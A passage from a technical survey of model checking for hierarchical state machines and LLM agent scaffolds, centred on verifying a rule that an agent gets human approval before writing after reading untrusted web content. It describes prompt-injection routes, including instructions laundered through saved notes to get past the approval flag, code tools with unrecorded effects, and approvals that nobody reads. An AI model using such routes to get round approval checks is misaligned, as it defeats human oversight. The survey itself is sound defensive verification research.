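This can make summaries valid again. Suppose each tool step, from *choose* to an exit, is one macro-step. Task 2 then cannot read between task 1's approval and task 1's write. Every tool step starts with the monitor in *clean* or *tainted*, and neither summary of the repaired TOOL STEP leads to *bad*. The approval rule therefore holds for any number of parallel tasks, and the checker does not have to explore their combinations. The result applies to the real scaffold only if the scaffold enforces the same restriction,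 for example with a lock that prevents other tasks from reading until an approved write finishes.

To fit an existing statechart to the language, the developer has to redirect transitions that cross levels through entry and exit points and replace references to other machines' states with variables. Bhaduri and Ramesh consider the language so different from traditional statecharts that its methods would be difficult to apply to them.

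### Assume-guarantee proofs

Sometimes a tool step takes too long to be a single macro-step, and other tasks have to act in the middle of it. The developer can then check one task at a time against a description of what the others may do. Alur, Grosu and Wang, in *Automated Refinement Checking for Asynchronous Processes*, state a rule for this. They write P < Q if every observable behaviour of process P is also a behaviour of specification Q, ignoring steps in which nothing observable changes. P ‖ Q means that P and Q run in parallel. To prove

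P₁ ‖ P₂ < Q₁ ‖ Q₂,

it is enough to prove two smaller statements:

- P₁ ‖ Q₂ < Q₁
- Q₁ ‖ P₂ < Q₂

Each process is checked together with the other's specification, which is usually much smaller than the other process itself. The proof of Q₁ assumes Q₂ and the proof of Q₂ assumes Q₁. This mutual assumption is sound because a process's next move depends only on what has already happened. Both specifications hold until the first step at which either process departs from its own, so one of the two checks would find that departure.

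The rule requires that no two processes control the same variable, which also ensures that they cannot block each other. Four tasks therefore cannot all update one shared write counter. Each could keep its own count for the others to read, or a separate process could control the counter.

To apply the rule to the parallel example, give each task a flag that it raises on an approval and lowers when it writes. Change TOOL STEP so that a task can go to *read* only while no other task's flag is up, and let a scheduler choose one task at a time to move. P₁ is task 1, and P₂ consists of the other three tasks. Q₁ has two requirements:

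- Task 1 never reads while another task's flag is up.
- Whenever task 1 writes, no task has read since task 1's last approval.

Q₂ places the same requirements on tasks 2 to 4. Together, Q₁ and Q₂ imply the approval rule for the whole system.

In the first check, task 1 runs alongside Q₂. It meets the first requirement because of the new condition on *read*, and the second because it goes straight from *approve* to *write* and Q₂ rules out reads by the other tasks in between. Without Q₂ the check would fail, because another task could read between those two steps, as in the violating run above.

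Q₂ replaces the other three tasks, which have 21³ = 9,261 combinations of states. A small flat machine can represent Q₂, so the checker can use summaries again, treating the state of Q₂ much like that of a monitor. All four tasks share one definition, so the checks for tasks 2 to 4 are the same apart from the names.

The developer has to supply the specifications Q₁ and Q₂. Mocha, the model checker that Alur, Grosu and Wang extended, generates the two smaller statements on request. A specification may have private variables, and the second requirement of Q₁ needs one to record whether any task has read since the approval. The developer then has to provide a "witness", a component that computes the private variable from the variables of the real processes. Alur, Grosu and Wang propose a heuristic for constructing witnesses automatically from the specification, and it worked in their case studies.

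When one of the smaller checks fails, the whole system may still be correct. The task may be faulty, the specification of the other tasks may be too weak, or the witness may be unsuitable. The developer has to examine the counterexample to find out which.

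## What tools gained by using the hierarchy

The bounds in the earlier sections are for the worst case. In practice, checkers have handled some very large statecharts without using the hierarchy, by storing sets of states compactly. To judge what using the hierarchy adds, we have to separate its effect from the effects of compact storage and of leaving out irrelevant parts of a model.

### Translating statecharts for flat checkers

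Translations most often target SMV, which stores whole sets of states as formulas, and SPIN, which visits states one at a time. Bhaduri and Ramesh describe several of these translations.

One SMV translation creates a variable for each composite state whose inner states are alternatives, and the variable stores the name of the current inner state. Its example is a television that is either working or waiting. The working state has two parallel regions, one for the image and one for the sound, each with two states. The waiting state also has two inner states. The translation needs four variables with two values each, which gives 16 combinations, but the television has only six configurations, four while working and two while waiting. As in Wąsowski's translation, the extra combinations come from leftover values in inactive parts of the chart.

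Applied literally to the running example, this translation would make a separate copy of the machine for every box and need 17 variables: one for ORCHESTRATOR, four for the tasks and twelve for the tool steps. These variables have 7 × 6¹⁶ (about 20 trillion) combinations of values, although the flat machine has only 87 states. Since only one task and one step are active at a time, a better translation could use three variables, with 7 × 6 × 6 = 252 combinations.

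A SPIN translation avoids the leftover values by giving each variable an extra value for "inactive". It also tests outer transitions before inner ones, so the generated program follows the hierarchy when it chooses a transition. SPIN still stores and searches flat configurations, however. Another SMV translation writes each nested chart as its own module, which keeps the hierarchy visible and makes the code easier to read, but SMV expands the modules into a flat system internally.

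### Searching sets of states

SMV can handle so many combinations because it represents a set of states as a binary decision diagram, or BDD. Each state is a string of bits. The diagram is a graph whose paths test the bits in a fixed order and end at "yes" if the state is in the set or "no" if it isn't. SMV stores identical parts of the graph only once.

For example, suppose a state consists of two ten-bit numbers, a and b, and the set contains the 1,024 states in which they are equal. If the diagram tests the first bit of a, then the first bit of b, and so on, it needs 30 nodes. If it tests all of a before any of b, it needs 3,069, because it must have a separate path for each value of a. The size of a BDD therefore depends on the order of the bits and on how the parts of the system depend on each other, and only loosely on the number of states.

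The checker searches by transforming whole sets. Let X be the bits of the current state, X′ the bits of the next state, and R(X, X′) the formula for the transitions. The states that can reach a set S in one transition are

Pre(S) = ∃X′ (R(X, X′) ∧ S(X′)).

To check a safety property, the checker can start with all the bad states and keep adding predecessors until the set stops growing. The property fails if the final set contains an initial state.

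### Two aircraft systems

In 2001, Chan, Anderson and colleagues reported in *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts* on two systems they had checked with SMV. The first, TCAS II, warns pilots about nearby aircraft and suggests how to avoid them. Its requirements fill about 400 pages in RSML, a language based on statecharts, and the team checked part of a preliminary version. The second distributes electrical power on the Boeing 777. Engineers had built the model of it for research, and the model leaves out much of the real system's logic.

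| | TCAS II | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean variables | 227 | 101 |
| Possible states | 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ | about 10²⁷ |
| Reachable states | at least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ | at least 10¹⁵ |

Both checks found errors. In the power model, a circuit breaker that recovered from a failure did not respond to its controller, because the recovery itself triggered no transition. One generator could then keep powering both main circuits when each should have had its own source, an error that extensive simulation had missed.

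These studies are weak evidence about nesting, however. Chan, Anderson and colleagues report in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements*, an earlier paper on TCAS II, that the hierarchy in the part they analysed was shallow and caused no special difficulty. Of the 227 bits in the model, 134 encoded altitudes and rates of climb, which had nothing to do with control flow, and only 55 encoded the states of machines. The complexity came mainly from the transition conditions, some of which ran to many pages.

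The power model was harder to check than TCAS II despite having fewer than half as many variables. At first Chan and colleagues could not complete any of the interesting checks. They traced much of the difficulty to how events coordinate the machines. A statechart reacts to an input in a series of small steps, and in this model the number of steps varied with what each machine did. A backward search therefore mixed states from different stages of different reactions, and the BDDs became very large.

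The remedy was a counter that makes every reaction take the same number of steps. It adds variables, states and rounds of search, but the BDDs shrink because the sets they represent become more regular. Without the counter, none of the checks for the five reported properties finished within two hours. On a series of artificial models, the counter made the search up to 19 times faster.

Several other changes helped:

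- **Excluding impossible combinations.** In TCAS II, many events can never occur together. Adding this fact to the transition formula made checks up to nine times faster.
- **Searching backward.** Searching forward from the initial states produced BDDs that could be a hundred or more times larger. Checks of hardware designs often show the opposite pattern.
- **Reusing the backward search.** When a property failed, finding a counterexample could take hours. It took seconds once the checker reused the sets it had already computed.
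- **Removing irrelevant parts.** Starting from the states and events in the property, a program follows dependencies backward through the transitions and drops everything it does not reach. For three of the five properties of the power model, this removed the backup system. The other two depended on the whole model.

None of these changes relies on nesting. The 2001 paper leaves nested states out of its explanations and treats each model as a set of parallel machines.

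### Hermes

Alur and colleagues built the Hermes checker for hierarchic reactive modules, the language with declared entries, exits and variables. Hermes keeps the hierarchy whether it searches states one at a time or as sets.

When Hermes searches states one at a time, it stores each state as a stack, with one layer of variables for each open level. If two states have the same values in a layer, they can share one copy of it in memory. In the running example, all the states inside step 2 of task 3 could share the layers for the orchestrator and the task.

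Alur and colleagues tested this on a model with three levels of nested counters. The search found 3,049 states in 138 seconds. These states contained 14,879 layers, but Hermes stored only 8,103, a saving of 45%. The hierarchy reduced memory use here, but the search still visited every state.

The symbolic search keeps a separate decision diagram for each point in the control flow, covering only the variables visible there. The formula for a transition also includes only the variables involved in it, whereas a typical flat encoding needs extra constraints to keep every other variable unchanged.

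On the same model, with counters of several sizes, Hermes's symbolic search needed much less time and memory than the existing checker Mocha. But Alur and colleagues had designed the model to illustrate nesting, sharing and local variables, so it favoured Hermes. The two checkers also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the hierarchy.

Hermes also found an error in a textbook's description of TCP, the protocol that makes data transmission on the internet reliable. The model had a client and a server that could each hold one unread message, and a newer message replaced an unread one. The error occurs when both sides close the connection at once:

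1. Each side sends a FIN message to say that it is closing.
2. The client reads the server's FIN and replies with an ACK.
3. The ACK reaches the server before the server has read the client's FIN, and replaces it.
4. The server reads the ACK and waits for a FIN, while the client waits for an ACK. Neither message will come.

Hermes found this deadlock after searching 2,277 states in 74 seconds. With room for two messages on each side, it found a similar deadlock after searching 3,535 states in 138 seconds. Hermes can therefore find real errors, but this example does not show that hierarchy helped, because the textbook describes TCP with an ordinary state diagram and Alur and colleagues did not run another checker on it for comparison.

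Alur and colleagues described their experimental data as "small so far", but they believed the conceptual case was strong enough to recommend checking a model directly if it is already hierarchical. They did not think they had enough evidence to recommend using hierarchical notation to make a system easier to check.

Neither sharing layers nor storing only the visible variables uses summaries. In slides from 2003, Alur adds that Hermes can reuse the search of a machine from an earlier call if the variables that the machine can read have the same values in both calls.

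The symbolic version of this idea is a macro-transition, a decision diagram that relates the values of the global variables at a machine's entry to their values at its exit. Once Hermes has computed the macro-transition, it can replace every box that calls the machine. Alur warns that this can take a lot of computation, because the macro-transition has to cover every path through the machine. The method is worthwhile mainly for machines with many callers or many local variables.

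### Procedure summaries in SLAM

*The SLAM Toolkit*, by Ball and Rajamani, describes three tools that apply summaries on a larger scale, to C programs with procedures. The tools run in a loop. C2bp turns the C program into a Boolean program, which Bebop checks using summaries. If Bebop finds a path to a violation, Newton checks whether the C program could follow it. If it couldn't, Newton finds further conditions to track, and the loop starts again.

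In *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, Ball and Rajamani applied SLAM to Windows NT device drivers to check safety properties such as the correct use of locks.

According to Ball and Rajamani, Bebop can check Boolean programs with several thousand lines, hundreds of procedures and several thousand variables in a few minutes. Alur and colleagues wrote in the same period that leading model checkers typically could not handle more than about a hundred state variables. Like Hermes, Bebop represents control flow explicitly and uses BDDs only for the data. Most variables in such programs are presumably local to one procedure, so each BDD can stay small even in a program with thousands of variables.

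This is good evidence that summaries work on programs of a useful size. It does not measure a speed-up over flattening, and recursive programs cannot be flattened. Bebop's running time alone does not show how much BDDs, local variables and summaries each contribute to its performance.

### visualSTATE

A clearer comparison comes from visualSTATE, a commercial tool for designing embedded software. It automatically checks each design for likely mistakes, such as transitions that can never occur and states that no run can enter. The number of checks grows with the size of the design, so even a fast check can take a long time when the tool has to repeat it thousands of times.

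Lind-Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues had already made such checks much faster for flat designs in *Verification of Large State/Event Systems Using Compositionality and Dependency Analysis*. Their checker starts with only the parallel machines named in the question. It looks for states from which those machines can reach the goal whatever the other machines do, and adds more machines only if it cannot yet answer. On a standard PC, it checked an industrial design with 1,421 parallel machines and 10⁴⁷⁶ states in under 20 minutes. The design had no hierarchy, so the gain came from BDDs and dependency analysis.

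In *Verification of Hierarchical State/Event Systems Using Reusability and Compositionality*, Behrmann, Larsen and colleagues (1999) found that this method performed poorly on nested designs. Flattening here means turning each composite state into its own parallel machine, as in Wąsowski's translation. To show that a run can enter a state nested 100 levels deep, the checker then has to show that about 100 machines can be in the right states at once. It repeats most of that work for the neighbouring states.

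They solved this by working from the outside in and reusing earlier results. Suppose the checker has already established that a run can enter step 2 of task 1 in the running example. Every such run starts the step at *choose*, and an edge leads from there to *write*. The checker can therefore determine that *write* is reachable in that step without examining the rest of the model.

In general, a composite state may have many entry points, including cross-level transitions into its middle. The checker searches backward from the goal inside the composite state, which can end in three ways:

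- The search covers every way of entering the composite state. The goal is then reachable, because the checker knows that a run can enter somehow.
- It covers only some of them. The checker cannot tell whether a run uses one of those, so it extends the search to the next state outward.
- It covers none of them, and nothing outside the parts already considered can affect the result. The goal is then unreachable.

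Alur and Yannakakis's algorithm reuses a result across calls to a shared machine, whereas Behrmann and colleagues reuse a result from one question to the next, so their method works even when no machines are shared. It also allows parallel regions and cross-level transitions, which complicate summaries. They left combining the two kinds of reuse to future research.

A flat and a hierarchical checker were tested against each other. Both used BDDs and the dependency method, so the main difference was that the hierarchical checker reused earlier answers. It was no slower than the flat checker on existing flat designs. The nested designs were generated artificially because suitable real ones were lacking. With 300 composite states, the flat checker's running time rose steeply as the nesting grew from one level to six, while the hierarchical checker became slightly faster.

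One generated model had 12 levels, 399 composite states with alternatives inside, and about 10²⁴⁰ configurations. The hierarchical checker took 26 seconds and the flat checker 497. Of the 1,265 questions that needed a search, the hierarchical checker answered 949, or 75%, without moving outward from the composite state where it began. On some other models, the flat checker took more than 180 times as long as the hierarchical one.

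However, the generator produced models that suited this method. Behrmann and colleagues expected parts of a good design to depend mostly on nearby parts, so they made conditions on distant states exponentially less likely. This also helps explain why the hierarchical checker handled deeper models more easily. In a model with only one level, all the parts are equally close and a condition can refer to any of them. A scaffold in which every tool step reads a shared store would probably benefit much less from this method.

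### A recent checker that flattens

Some newer tools still flatten the hierarchy. *HYASM*, a 2023 checker, takes C programs without recursive procedure calls and builds a hierarchical machine with one component per procedure. It then flattens that machine and passes it to YASM, an existing symbolic checker. Ferrando, Malvone and colleagues justify this by citing complexity results showing that exponential growth is hard to avoid for CTL, and by observing that real systems are often only a few levels deep.

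An experiment compared HYASM with YASM's usual treatment of procedures on generated programs of up to about 1,000 lines. With 100 calls to the same procedure, HYASM took 475 milliseconds and YASM took 679. With 100 calls to different procedures, HYASM took 1,063 milliseconds and YASM took 1,107. YASM failed on the programs with nested calls, so its times for those are not comparable.

These results show that flattening can be quick when it adds few states. In the first group of programs, 100 calls to one procedure produce 100 copies, so the flat machine grows only in proportion to the number of calls. In the other two groups, each procedure has one caller, so flattening makes no extra copies. None of the programs reuses procedures at several levels, which would multiply the number of copies at each level.

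The tests also checked a simpler property than CTL formulas in general, namely whether some run reaches the end of the program. The linear-time search can check this without making any copies.

### Separating hierarchy from encoding

Only the visualSTATE experiment compares the speed of two similar checkers, one of which uses the hierarchy. Its 19-fold speedup on a 12-level model is therefore the best measurement of how much time the hierarchy can save, though the model is artificial and has mostly local dependencies. Hermes's 45% reduction in stored layers also comes from the hierarchy, but it saves memory. The gains on TCAS II and the Boeing model came from better encodings and from removing irrelevant parts, and a flat checker can use both.

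None of these experiments isolates the saving that the theory predicts most clearly, which comes from searching a shared machine once instead of once per copy. Isolating it would take a model with reuse at several levels and a single checker that can run with or without summaries. Bebop comes closest, but it has no flat version to compare with.

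## What is proved when the language model is a black box

Every run of the repaired example obeys the approval rule, but the example is a finite machine, and the real agent contains a language model that no checker can search exhaustively. The result also applies to the real agent if four premises hold, none of which concerns how the language model works.

### From the machine to the real agent

1. The machine contains every transition that the scaffold permits, with the right labels.
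2. Every action that the rule mentions passes through a scaffold transition.
3. At each model call, the machine allows every output that the scaffold would accept.
4. The rule is a safety property over the events that these transitions record.

The proof compares a real run with the machine one move at a time. Both begin at *start*. Suppose they have matched so far. If the scaffold's code makes the next move, the machine has the same transition. If the model makes the next choice, the scaffold either accepts or rejects the output. The machine has a transition for every accepted output. A rejection records no event, and the machine can stay where it is. No event in the rule can happen between transitions, so both runs record the same events. By induction, every finite part of a real run matches a run of the machine.

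If a complete search of the machine finds no violation, no real run breaks the rule. Because the rule is a safety property, any real run that broke it would do so within a finite number of steps. The machine would have a run with the same events, and the search would have found it.

This argument does not use the model's weights, training or prompt, so the developer can replace the model without repeating the check, as long as the scaffold still accepts the same outputs. The argument also covers a model that follows instructions hidden in a web page, because those instructions can only change which accepted output the model produces. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, likewise treats the model as an adversary limited only by the interface through which it requests tools. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, recommends model checking with the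 model's outputs as free choices, but lists state explosion in long tasks as an obstacle.

When the language model can choose freely at each call, listing every possible sequence of calls soon becomes impossible as runs get longer. With ten permitted capabilities and eight tool calls, Metere counts 11⁸ sequences, about 214 million, because each call may also request something outside the permitted set. A state search visits each pair of machine and monitor states once, however many sequences lead there, so it doesn't have to list them.

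Tool results and human decisions need the same treatment, because the scaffold does not control them either. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, describe an agent that releases software. An incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has begun, so the scaffold needs a later step that it can still refuse. Checking a machine without a transition for the freeze would miss this problem.

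Some systems assume more about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks workflows assuming that a model step can produce a result that meets its postconditions if its preconditions hold. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) also treats the decisions of AI systems and people as assumptions, written as contracts. Such assumptions let a checker reason about what a step's output contains, but its conclusion holds only when the model behaves as assumed.

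### Why liveness properties need more

A real run can stop where the machine would continue. In the running example, *approve* leads only to *write*, so the machine satisfies the follow-through rule. But if the real scaffold crashes after an approval, or waits forever for a tool, the write never happens. The developer has to add a progress assumption, which is that the scaffold always takes its next step if it has one.

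Loops that depend on the model need a further assumption. Suppose a failed tool step returned to *choose* instead of ending the task, and the rule required the agent to finish eventually. The checker would report a run in which the model makes the same failing choice forever. A fairness assumption can exclude such runs, for example by requiring the model to take every option infinitely often if it faces the same choice infinitely often. But this assumes something about the model's behavior, and a model that keeps repeating one mistake would violate it.

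*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out liveness for a related reason. In this system, a language model designs a protocol for coordinating several agents, and a model checker tests it. A reviewer in such a protocol may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, so requiring every run to finish would rule out correct protocols.

The scaffold can instead enforce a limit, such as at most nine retries per task. The model then cannot keep the loop going forever, and the limit itself is a safety property. Checking takes only modestly more work if TOOL STEP cannot access the counter. For the retry counter described earlier, a reachability search needed at most 73 entries instead of 19.

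### False alarms

In the original TOOL STEP, the checker reports that the agent can read a page and then write without approval. A well-trained model with a clear prompt might never do this, but a rule in the prompt is, as Gu and Zhu put it, "only a request to the LLM". The report is correct about the scaffold, which doesn't prevent the write and so leaves the model's behaviour as the only protection. That may be enough if nobody hostile can influence the model, but an attacker can put instructions in a web page.

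Other false alarms come from runs that the scaffold's own code rules out. Suppose the developer keeps the edge from *choose* to *write* but adds a flag. The scaffold sets the flag when the agent reads, clears it at an approval, and refuses direct writes while it is set. The real agent now obeys the approval rule, but if the extracted machine contains the edge without its condition, the checker still reports the old violation. Xavier and colleagues' checker treats every conditional edge as possible to avoid missing any violation, and they accept the false alarms that result. They have not measured how often these occur.

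The repair is to add the flag to the machine. SLAM's loop automates this kind of refinement for C programs. A Boolean variable can double the number of flat states and quadruple the entries in the hierarchical search. Here it adds no states or entries, because the flag is set exactly when the monitor is in *tainted*. The search stores 46 entries, as it did for the simpler repair.

### Transitions missing from the machine

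Xavier and colleagues call an extractor correct if its graph has exactly one node for each step of the workflow and an edge exactly where the workflow permits a transition. For the safety argument, the graph may have extra edges, which can cause false alarms, but it must include every permitted transition, because a missing edge can hide a violation. An extractor might easily miss an exception handler, such as one that continues with the write after an approval request times out.

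Wrong labels can do the same damage. Xavier and colleagues' extractor for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, recognizes a human review step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a review step called *manager sign-off* for a model call, which could cause a false alarm. It might also mistake a model call named *reply to human* for a review, which could make the checker miss a violation. One remedy they suggest is for developers to mark human steps explicitly.

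The machine also has to match what the scaffold enforces at run time. TraceFix copies each agent's part of the checked protocol into its prompt. A monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels, and the runtime enforces exclusive locks, but the order of steps depends on whether the model follows the prompt. Although the checker had ruled out deadlock in every protocol, 8.8% of the 432 test runs with GPT-5 mini ended in deadlock or in livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps out of order.

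An accurate machine for this runtime would let agents perform the permitted operations in any order, and the checker would presumably find deadlocks in it. Xia and colleagues suggest that the runtime could instead track each agent's position in the protocol. This would add no states to the check, because the machine already contains those positions. But stricter enforcement can keep agents from completing their tasks. When a mediator handled all locks and messages, the agents could no longer work around failed tools. The rate of deadlock and livelock fell to 4.5%, but the share of runs that met every objective also fell, from 81.5% to 44.7%.

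Simplifying the machine to speed up the check can also make it differ from the running system. The model checker timed out in 5 of TraceFix's 29 repair attempts. Some of the resulting repairs simplified the agents' retries in the machine but left them unchanged in the running system.

A workflow may also change after the check, since some frameworks let a program add agents or transitions during a run. The scaffold can forbid such changes or repeat the check before continuing. With summaries, the checker only has to redo the changed machine and the machines that call it, directly or indirectly. After a change to TASK in the repaired example, the 14 entries for TOOL STEP remain valid, and the checker recomputes the rest, which numbered 32 in the original version.

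The new check must start from the agent's current position and monitor state. Suppose the agent has just read a page when the scaffold replaces its remaining work with one step of the original TOOL STEP. That step is safe from *clean* but not from *tainted*, so a check starting from *clean* would miss the danger. If the scaffold can only switch m optional parts on or off, the developer can check every version in advance with m Boolean variables, which multiply the number of flat states by up to 2^m.

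### Tools with unrecorded effects

Suppose the developer adds a tool that runs any code the model writes. The scaffold records one event, *run code*, but the code can fetch web pages, change files and send data. If *run code* carries no label, the repaired example still passes the check, although the agent can now read and write without the scaffold recording it.

The safe default is to assume such a tool can do anything. In Metere's analysis, any script that uses constructs such as eval or exec, which run text as code, counts as capable of every effect. In the running example, one call could then contain a read followed by a write, so the check would fail immediately. Asking for approval before the call would not help, because the read would come after the approval.

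The developer therefore has to restrict the tool. If a sandbox blocks the network and discards every change to files, *run code* can be an ordinary node without a label. The node then adds at most four entries to the hierarchical search and 12 states to the flat machine. If the code may fetch pages but change nothing, the node needs the label *read*, though this is still risky because a request to a web server can carry data out. A more flexible sandbox could pass each network request and file change back to the scaffold, which would record it as a separate event.

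Ordinary tools have a milder form of the same problem. Gu and Zhu's system blocks an action that the workflow does not permit at that point, but it does not catch a secret in the arguments of a permitted call. Metere's guarantee does not cover sensitive information that the model reveals in a plain message. A rule can cover these cases only if the scaffold records events about content and another component classifies that content correctly.

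### Memory and files

The assumption of free choice holds even if the model has memory. Whatever the model remembers, it still has to produce an output that the scaffold accepts, and the machine allows every such output. Memory causes problems when a rule is really about where information goes and the recorded events do not show where it went.

The scaffold with the flag allows direct writes when the agent has read nothing since the last approval. The agent can read a web page, save a note about it, and then get approval for an unrelated write. That approval clears the flag, so the agent can later load the note, follow an instruction copied from the page, and write without approval. This run satisfies the approval rule as written because loading a note is not a *read* event. Notes that persist between runs have the same effect, since each new run starts in *clean*.

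The simplest repair is to label every load as *read*. This needs no extra variables, but it requires approval even after the agent loads a harmless note. A more precise repair gives each file a Boolean variable that records whether the file may contain untrusted text. Loading a file then counts as a read only if its variable is set. If files persist between runs, the check must also cover runs that begin with some variables already set.

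The table shows the maximum size of each search, with two monitor states and without the extra nodes for saving and loading. The larger model adds two more levels of shared calls to the running example.

| Files tracked | Running example, hierarchical entries | Running example, flat pairs | Larger model, hierarchical entries | Larger model, flat pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 174 | 140 | 4,386 |
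| 1 | 304 | 348 | 560 | 8,772 |
| 2 | 1,216 | 696 | 2,240 | 17,544 |
| 3 | 4,864 | 1,392 | 8,960 | 35,088 |

For the small scaffold, flattening has the smaller worst case once the machine tracks two files. For the larger model, the hierarchy still helps when the machine tracks three. In either case, the variables must stay simple. Gu and Zhu suggest representing an email by its class instead of its text, and they warn that expanding even finite data values into separate states can make a model exponentially larger.

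### Approvals that nobody reads

In the machine, *approve* means only that the scaffold received an approval. A reviewer who clicks the button without reading produces the same event as one who studies the request. Morris and colleagues note that people often trust machine output too much and stop reviewing it critically. Metere's guarantee does not cover operators who approve under pressure or because someone has tricked them. Adding states to the machine cannot solve this, because the scaffold cannot observe whether the reviewer paid attention.

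The developer can at least make each approval cover less. In Gu and Zhu's system, an approval authorizes one action and can carry a digest, a short fingerprint of the approved file. The approval rule is looser because one approval can cover many writes. If the developer requires a separate approval for every write once the agent has read something untrusted, the monitor needs three states besides *bad*, which raises the worst case for the running example from 76 entries to 171. The machine does not have to store the digest if the scaffold refuses any write that does not match it, because one transition for a match and one for a refusal are enough.

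*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes tests for the scaffold's part in an approval. They check that the run halts before any side effect and then behaves as specified after a simulated approval or rejection. Such tests support the premise that the machine has the right transitions around *approve*, but they do not involve a human decision.

The formula may also fail to express what the developer meant. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models kept the intended meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language.

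### Measured probabilities instead of free choice

Free choice treats an output that the model produces once in a million calls the same as one that it produces every time. Probabilistic model checking can distinguish them. It represents the agent as a Markov chain, in which every transition has a probability, and checks formulas in PCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities. For example, P≥0.99(G ¬bad) requires that a run avoids *bad* with probability at least 0.99.

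The original TOOL STEP allows a direct write. Suppose steps never fail, the agent reads with probability 0.5 in each step, and in the step after a read it writes without approval with probability 0.001. A violation can occur in any of the 12 steps except the first, so its probability over the whole run is about 11 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.55%. An ordinary check would establish only that a violation is possible.

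Probabilities can also replace the fairness assumption for some liveness properties. If each attempt at a step independently succeeds with probability 0.9, three failures in a row have probability 0.001, and an agent that keeps retrying eventually succeeds with probability 1.

These results are only as accurate as the estimates. Suppose the developer observes 1,000 choices after a read and sees no direct write. Estimating the probability of a direct write as zero would make a violation look impossible. But if the true probability were 0.003, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no direct write about 5% of the time, and the chance of a violation per run would be about 1.6%. More data from ordinary use would not show what happens under attack, because an attacker can look for a page that makes the model write almost every time.

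*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. For a household agent, it reduces each state to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts the transitions between combinations of these facts. During a run, it intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In tests with GPT-4o mini, an older model, warning the agent in its prompt reduced the unsafe rate from 40.63% to 14.07%, but also reduced task completion from 59.38% to 47.74%.

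The estimates were clearly useful in these tests, but they are not guarantees. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the type of guarantee. An error of 0.1 is far larger than the 0.0055 in the example above. The calculation assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the past that affects the agent's next step, so the bounds do not cover errors from a poor choice of facts.

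*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) queries the language model in every reachable state, so its choices don't have to be estimated. The tool describes each state in a prompt, takes the model's answer as the agent's action, and adds the states that can follow to those it will query. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes exact results. In one test, the agent had to cross a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares, where it often slipped sideways. Four of the five small open language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or higher. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four states, too few for any route to the goal.

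The results are exact only for a fixed random seed and a prompt that contains just the current state. A new prompt or model requires a new check. Most agents keep a history in the prompt, which greatly increases the number of queries. In the original running example, 265,720 different sequences of earlier actions can lead to the model's next choice, even if page content makes no difference.

Dependence on history also makes summaries harder to reuse. If a summary stored the probability of each exit instead of just whether a run can reach it, the checker could reuse it only where the model chooses with the same frequencies. A model that sees its history may well behave differently in step 1 of task 1 and in step 3 of task 4, and TOOL STEP would then need up to 12 separate summaries for each monitor state. Free choice avoids this because it allows the same outputs in every context.

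Gross and colleagues start by modeling the environment as a Markov decision process, which allows both free choices and probabilities. A developer could leave the language model's choices free and use measured frequencies only for events such as tool failures. The checker would then compute the highest probability of a violation over everything the language model might do. For the repaired example, that probability is zero whatever the frequencies are.

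## How checkers for agent workflows handle nesting

In a hierarchical machine, control enters a box at the called machine's entry, leaves through one of its exits and continues in the caller. Agent frameworks support this pattern, but they also let agents run in parallel, jump out of a nested workflow or pass control to another agent permanently. The existing checkers differ mainly in which of these patterns they can represent.

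### Ways of nesting agents

Xavier and colleagues built extractors for four frameworks, which describe workflows differently. In LangGraph, the developer adds nodes and edges to a graph. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) builds a tree of sequential, parallel and loop agents. CrewAI takes a list of tasks, which run in order or under a manager. AutoGen sets up a group conversation, in which a fixed rotation or a selector decides which agent speaks next.

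The table matches the main constructs for nesting, from these and similar frameworks, with the features discussed in earlier sections.

| Construct | Where control goes afterwards | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph graph used as a node of another graph | to the next node of the outer graph | box |
| LangGraph jump from an inner graph to its parent graph | to whichever node the jump names | cross-level transition |
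| ADK sequential agent | from each sub-agent to the next | boxes in a row |
| ADK loop agent | from the last sub-agent back to the first | boxes in a cycle |
| ADK parallel agent | onward when all sub-agents finish | parallel regions |
| Agent called as a tool | back to the calling agent | box, possibly recursive |
| Handoff to another agent | wherever the new agent sends it | ordinary or cross-level transition |

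The linear-time search from the earlier sections handles every construct that behaves like a box. It can also handle jumps to the parent graph if the developer gives the inner graph one extra exit for each destination, like the exit *cancelled* that handled interrupts in the running example.

Flattening an ADK agent tree adds no states, because each agent has one parent and no two callers share an agent. To build the running example in ADK, a developer would construct twelve separate tool steps, perhaps by calling the same Python function twelve times, so the copies exist before any checker runs. The sharing is still in the source code, but a checker that reads only the finished tree would have to compare subtrees to find it.

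### Handoffs and returns

A handoff between agents can look like a call, but control may not return automatically. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives an example based on an ADK tutorial. The main agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. A model transfers control by calling a tool named transfer_to_agent with the name of the destination. After saying hello, the greeting agent should return control to the main agent, but it does so only if its model makes the right tool call.

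Control returned correctly in all ten runs when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but three out of ten runs failed when the greeting and farewell agents used a small Llama 3.2 model. In a typical failure, the greeting agent said hello, transferred control to itself and then told the user that it had no access to current weather data. Both models are old, and a current model might never make this mistake, but the scaffold still permits it.

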